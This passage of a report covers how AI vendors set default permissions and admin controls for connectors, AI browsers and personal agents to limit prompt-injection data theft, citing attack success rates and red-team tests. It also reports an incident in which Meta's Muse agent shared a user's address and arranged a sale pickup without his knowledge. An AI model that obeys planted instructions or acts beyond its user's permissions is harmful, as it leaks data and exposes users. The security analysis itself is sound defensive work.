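Apps, OpenAI's name for connectors, are the largest remaining route for data to leave. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change them, where these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every app, because some important work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps and actions to leave on, so Lockdown Mode's strictness can vary between companies.

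OpenAI gives administrators these grades:

| Grade | App or action | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Reading or writing through an untrusted app | Administrators should enable only apps they trust |
| High risk | Writing through a trusted app when many people, or unknown people, can see the result | An attacker may be among them |
| Medium risk | Writing through a trusted app when few people can see the result | Safe only if the administrator trusts everyone who can see it |
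| Medium risk | Reading through a trusted app | Changes nothing outside, but brings in data worth stealing |
| Medium risk | Searching an index that an administrator manages | Needs fewer outside requests, but can expose sensitive information |

None of these is graded low. The risk of letting a model write somewhere depends mainly on who can see the result. A comment on a public bug report can expose a stolen password to anyone who reads the page, whereas an attacker would need a finance account to read a note in a folder that only the finance team can open.

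The grades measure how easily data could get out, so a deployer shouldn't use them to judge what comes in. A company may have good reason to trust its mail provider's app, but strangers wrote much of the mail. Anthropic warns its customers that an audited connector "isn't the same as audited data". A GitHub connector can pass every review and still load a project description in which an attacker has planted instructions.

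OpenAI says the mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but cannot rule it out. Data might still escape through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques. The company gives no attack success rate with the mode on or off, so an administrator can see which routes the mode closes but not how many thefts it would prevent.

Willison also concludes that ChatGPT without Lockdown Mode lacks robust protection against a sufficiently determined thief. That seems right, since OpenAI probably wouldn't disable popular features to stop thefts that were already impossible. This doesn't mean such thefts are common. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, argues that giving up the features is worthwhile only for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle.

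### Elevated Risk labels

For everyone else, OpenAI relies partly on warnings. In February 2026 it began putting the same "Elevated Risk" label on a few features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. Most of them use the network, and OpenAI thinks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully deal with their risks. For example, when a programmer gives Codex internet access, OpenAI explains on the settings screen what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. The programmer can also limit Codex to approved sites.

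The label leaves the choice to the user, who knows the task but probably not the attack success rate. It also applies to one feature at a time. Internet access has the same label for a coding agent working on a public hobby project, where the risk is small, as for one that can also read a folder of customer records, where the risk is much larger.

OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use. It has not published a rate or test for making that decision, so users will have to trust the company's judgment.

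### What office assistants allow by default

Lockdown Mode and the labels modify a product that is open by default. Defaults matter more, because they apply even when nobody makes a decision.

| Channel | Default for organisations | Administrator's main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Web search in Microsoft 365 Copilot | On | On, off, or off only in Work mode, for chosen groups |
| Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other Workspace apps in Gemini | On from general release in 2025 | On or off for a department or group |
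| Claude's connectors | Off until an owner adds them and each member signs in | Allow, require approval for, or block each action |
| Claude in Chrome, a browser extension | On | On or off, with lists of allowed and blocked sites |
| The browser built into Claude's desktop app | On | On or off, under the same site lists |

Microsoft leaves Copilot's web search on unless an administrator sets a policy. One policy option turns search off only in Work mode, where Copilot draws on company mail and files. Staff can then use private documents in Work mode and search the web outside it, a separation much like the one Meta's Rule of Two requires. Users can turn search off for themselves, but they can't turn it on if the administrator has disabled it.

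Most of Microsoft's guidance on this setting concerns data going out. Copilot's Bing searches can reveal something about a user's files, although Copilot doesn't send Bing whole files. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks whether a company called Fabrikam has announced a plan similar to the one in an internal strategy document. Copilot searches for Fabrikam's announcements on clean energy policy, which reveals the document's subject. Microsoft removes the customer's identity from such searches, but its standard data protection addendum doesn't cover them, and neither do its commitments on US health privacy law or on keeping data in the EU. Those terms apply even if an administrator never looks at the setting.

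To reduce this leak, administrators can block web searches when a prompt contains sensitive types of information, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Extends Its Ability to Control Copilot Processing*. That check applies to what the user typed, so it would not stop an instruction planted in a search result.

Google (2025) turned on the setting for Workspace apps in Gemini by default when the feature left testing, arguing that switching between apps is tedious and that Gemini helps more when it has more context. The new default replaced whatever administrators had chosen during the test period, as Google told them in *Turn Workspace apps in Gemini on or off (Beta)*, so those who had kept the feature off had to decide again.

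Google's control is also coarser than Anthropic's, because a single setting covers Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Docs, Keep and Tasks. An administrator can turn the setting on for some departments and off for others, but can't let staff give Gemini a file from Drive, a fairly narrow channel, without also opening Gmail, where any stranger can send a message.

Claude's connectors are off until an owner, Anthropic's term for a senior administrator, adds each one. Anthropic then normally requires every member to sign in before Claude can use it. The owner can let Claude search and summarise email but not send any, and members can't override that. When Anthropic gave its Microsoft 365 connector the ability to send mail and change files in July 2026, it required fresh consent from an administrator, according to its *Release notes* (2026), so a company's earlier approval for reading did not extend to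 sending.

The service that stores the data can also set a default. Box, which hosts files for companies, made ChatGPT and Claude integrations part of its standard set-up on 8 September 2026. According to Box's *ChatGPT and Claude moving to Added by Default on September 8*, administrators can turn off individual actions, but they can opt out of the new default only by disabling the integration completely, which also removes it for staff who want it.

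### A default that changed in ten weeks

Anthropic's browser extension is the best-documented case of a company using attack success rates to decide to open a channel. In late August 2026, Anthropic kept it off by default for Enterprise customers. By the start of November, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, it was on unless the customer had already disabled it. For organisations that have switched on Claude's settings for US health privacy law, it stays off until an owner turns it on.

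"On" here means that staff may install the extension. The setting has no effect until someone does, but that person may not be the one who would have assessed the risk for the company.

Anthropic says in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that improved defences gave it the confidence to release the extension more widely. No attacks in its original browser test still succeeded against its newer models, even without probes, so it retired that test and wrote a harder one with professional red-teamers. Of the attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5 without additional safeguards. With probes and a classifier that checks actions, none succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low severity.

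These are good results, but the same announcement shows that such evidence can be unstable. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported a 1.4% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards. In the harder test, the rate against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of that time was 16.7%, about twelve times as high. Some of the difference may come from new settings and from counting only attacks that the model saw. Still, a deployer who required a rate below 2% would have approved that set-up in 2025 and rejected it on the later test.

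Anthropic has not named a rate at which it would open the extension by default or close it again. The release also removed another kind of safeguard by letting Claude approve actions itself when the classifier labels them safe, although users can go back to approving each one.

Anthropic advises administrators to start with a restrictive list of allowed sites and expand it later, but the default settings include no such list. By default, staff can also import cookies into the built-in browser, so that websites open with the user already signed in. This is convenient for sites such as an expenses portal, but it removes the main security advantage of a separate browser.

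### Personal agents and the missing administrator

With a personal agent, the user makes most of these decisions alone. OpenAI's Dots are agents that each have their own computer and keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that they work across the apps the user connects, follow rules the user writes, and go through a separate check before acting.

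Since 2 December 2026, a Dot has also been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the Dot asks to sign in, the user checks the address and approves, and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. With the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password. But if the Dot follows a planted instruction while it is signed in, it can act on the account without the password. OpenAI says its defences against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

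Meta assumed that Muse would sometimes be under attack, so the agent never holds the user's real login details and cannot override Sentinel. But Muse can write new connectors for services that Meta never considered, so nobody can list in advance every channel it might open.

Employers have little say in which channels their staff open to Muse. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) found no console for administrators and no way to export a record of the agent's actions to a company's security tools. An employee can connect a work mailbox with a few clicks. If the employee gives Muse an API key, a kind of password for software, monitoring that looks only for apps to which staff have formally granted access won't detect the connection. Columbus tested Muse with a personal account, so it is unclear how often a company's other controls would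 catch it.

Anthropic gives employers some of that control by letting Enterprise customers stop staff from connecting the company's accounts to a Claude account outside the organisation.

Users of personal agents may also lose track of what they have allowed. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes a man who had Muse sell an item for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out his address and arranged a pickup, but he did not realise that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones he had already given. As far as anyone knows, no attacker was involved, but a dishonest buyer would have had the same access to the agent.

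### Official and industry advice

So far, governments have offered principles rather than thresholds. In a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable, so each organisation is left to decide how much risk it can accept. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was still collecting evidence on how to secure agents in early 2026, and Anthropic submitted a response that March.

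The research firm Gartner went further and advised companies to block AI browsers. That advice is easy to follow and doesn't require administrators to compare safeguards. Some specialists share Gartner's concern. One told Fortune (2025) that ordinary browsers treat the web as untrusted, while AI browsers let a page's content shape what the browser does.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that sell these agents, would rather restrict agents than block them. In its June 2026 brief, it recommends that developers train models to resist attacks, deployers isolate agents and limit their permissions, and users understand the permissions they grant. For an email agent, it suggests restrictions much like those in Meta's three Email-Bot designs.

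Ideally, an agent would get each permission when a task requires it and lose it straight afterwards. But the brief acknowledges that much of an agent's value lies in recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from new email, and that the permission for those jobs would hardly ever lapse.

### What organisations do with the numbers

There is little evidence on how administrators choose channels in practice, and it doesn't involve attack success rates. Microsoft has described how it governs connections between models and tools internally. Its staff watch for warning signs, such as a tool whose description changes unexpectedly, an attempt to edit something important without the user's consent, or an unusual pattern of tool choices. These signs can reveal an attack in progress, but they don't measure how often attacks would succeed.

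Anthropic's suggested pilot for its browser extension is similar. The administrator allows a few trusted sites, limits who can install the extension, collects feedback, and expands access "as you become comfortable with the extension's behavior". A few weeks of normal use will show whether the extension saves time, but are unlikely to include a skilled attack, so staff can become comfortable with an extension that would fail against one.

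Surveys of unapproved AI use don't show how administrators made their decisions, because they only count what employees do. Measured rates seem to matter mainly to the product companies, which have the resources to produce them.

### Open by default, or only on demonstrated need

Opening channels by default has real benefits. An assistant that can't read the calendar is little use for arranging meetings, and most people never change a default setting. Closing a channel also leads some staff to use personal agents that their employer can't see. Safeguards have improved too. Anthropic reports that a single injection attempt succeeds against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark.

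Critics reply that the average success rate of a single attack is the wrong measure. Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade". Anthropic's figure rises to 5–6% when the attacker has 100 attempts and can adapt, and the company accepts that defences inside the model will never be fully effective.

Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different numbers of customers. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, a small firm that receives one malicious email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful attack, and might reasonably accept that risk for a useful assistant. A product company that opens the channel for a million mailboxes could see 1,000 successful attacks from a single mass mailing. Real mass mailings are probably weaker than benchmark attacks, but a rate that one customer would tolerate can still alarm the company that sets the default.

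The other approach is to open a channel only when someone shows a need for it. The review can be short. For example, Anthropic lets members request a connector, which an owner can approve or decline, and the requests show which channels people want. The feature is on by default for Team customers and off by default for Enterprise customers. This approach works only if owners answer requests quickly.

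A third position is to leave reading open and restrict actions. Teaching slides from UT Austin apply this to coding agents, which may read and edit a project's files freely, since a programmer can undo the edits, but must ask before installing a package or publishing anything. Sophos, a security company, points out that this is hard to maintain outside coding because people want agents that read their data, take in outside information and act. Those are the three parts of the lethal trifecta.

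This third position fits the evidence best where theft is the main worry. But it doesn't prevent false summaries, it doesn't cover tools that seem only to read but can also send, and it works only if requests for approval are rare.

The case for an open default is strong for web search in an assistant that holds no private data, but weak for a browser that is signed in to a user's accounts. The stakes also differ between customers, and companies already set defaults accordingly in a few cases. Microsoft turns Copilot's web search off for customers in its US Government Community Cloud until an administrator chooses otherwise, and Anthropic does the same with its browsers for organisations that handle health records. A law firm or a payroll company may hold data just as sensitive, but it gets the ordinary default unless its administrator changes it.
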